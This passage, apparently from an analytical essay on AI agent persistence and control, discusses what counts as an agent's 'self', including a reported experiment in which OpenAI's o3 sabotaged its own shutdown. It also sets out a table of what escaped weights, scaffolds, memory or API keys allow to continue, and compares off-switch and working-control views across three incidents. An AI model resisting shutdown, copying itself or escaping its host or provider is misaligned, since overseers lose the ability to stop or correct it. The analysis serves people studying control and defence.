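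Even a complete copy might not fulfill the original agent's goals, because some goals specify who must achieve them. Someone who wants to climb a mountain isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it, and an agent trained to be helpful may similarly aim to do the helping itself. Such an agent would have no reason to treat its copy's survival as its own.

There is limited evidence on what models count as themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend their self-interest to copies. However, a more dramatic prompt could change a model's behaviour for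 other reasons, so the result is weak evidence of what a model counts as itself.

When an agent's model is replaced, everything except the weights may survive. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines an agent by its stored identity, memory and code, and treats both the model and the harness as replaceable. By that definition, an agent that switches from Claude to Gemini is still the same agent.

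*Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes an agent of this kind, Ada, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet but has its identity stored entirely outside the weights. A document sets out eleven values, and the software inserts a fixed statement of who Ada is into every request. Anthropic could cut Ada off from Claude, but the files would remain, and Ada's owner could connect them to a different model.

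The new model might behave differently, though. If it refused to follow the files left by a criminal agent, the agent's activity would end even though its memory survived. Victims would notice little difference if the new model did follow the files, whether or not it counted as the same agent.

Qu and colleagues avoid part of the problem by applying persistence to a "lineage" of copies instead of a particular copy. This is more useful to defenders, who need to know what can continue and who can interrupt it.

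| What gets out | What can continue | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | The model's abilities, once someone supplies hardware and instructions | Whoever owns the machine on which somebody runs them |
| Scaffold, memory and an API key | The same task, with the same access | The provider or the host |
| Scaffold, memory and weights | The same task, without a provider | The host |

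It makes little sense to say that an agent has escaped without saying from whom. For example, an agent that copies its scaffold and API key to an outside server has escaped its original host but not its provider.

An agent can also leave behind things an attacker can use after it is gone. On 19 July, agents that were new by almost any test found the key and code that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems, and both still worked.

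### Three cases

| View | July 2026 agents | Palisade chain of copies | Agent that Symantec captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Controlled throughout, because OpenAI alone could stop them | Controlled, because the researchers alone could stop it | Controlled by its operators, but defenders had no single switch |
| Working control | Uncontrolled while OpenAI was unaware of what they were doing | Controlled, because the researchers were watching and ready to act | Controlled by its operators and by nobody else |
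| Degrees | One party and a low cost, but nearly eight days to notice | One party, little delay and little cost | One party for the operators; for defenders, a large and unknown number |

The off-switch and working-control views directly conflict only over the July agents. The off-switch view better explains why the shutdown was quick once it began, while the working-control view better explains the week before, when OpenAI's power over the agents did not help Hugging Face.

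If the off-switch view applies to any agent that one party can stop, all three views class the Palisade chain as controlled, even though every copy ran its own weights, which is supposed to make an agent harder to shut down. The researchers had authorised the copying and kept access to all four machines. If they had lost that access after the last copy started, the classifications would have changed even with the same software, because stopping every copy would then have required all three cloud companies to act.

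The main disagreement about the agent that Symantec captured is over whose control counts. Its operators could presumably have ended it by stopping the scaffold, while its victims could protect only their own servers. Arresting the operators might even make matters worse for a while. If the police detained them while the agent was still partway through its 100,000 permitted steps, the only people able to stop it directly would be in custody, and investigators would need their logins to do it themselves.
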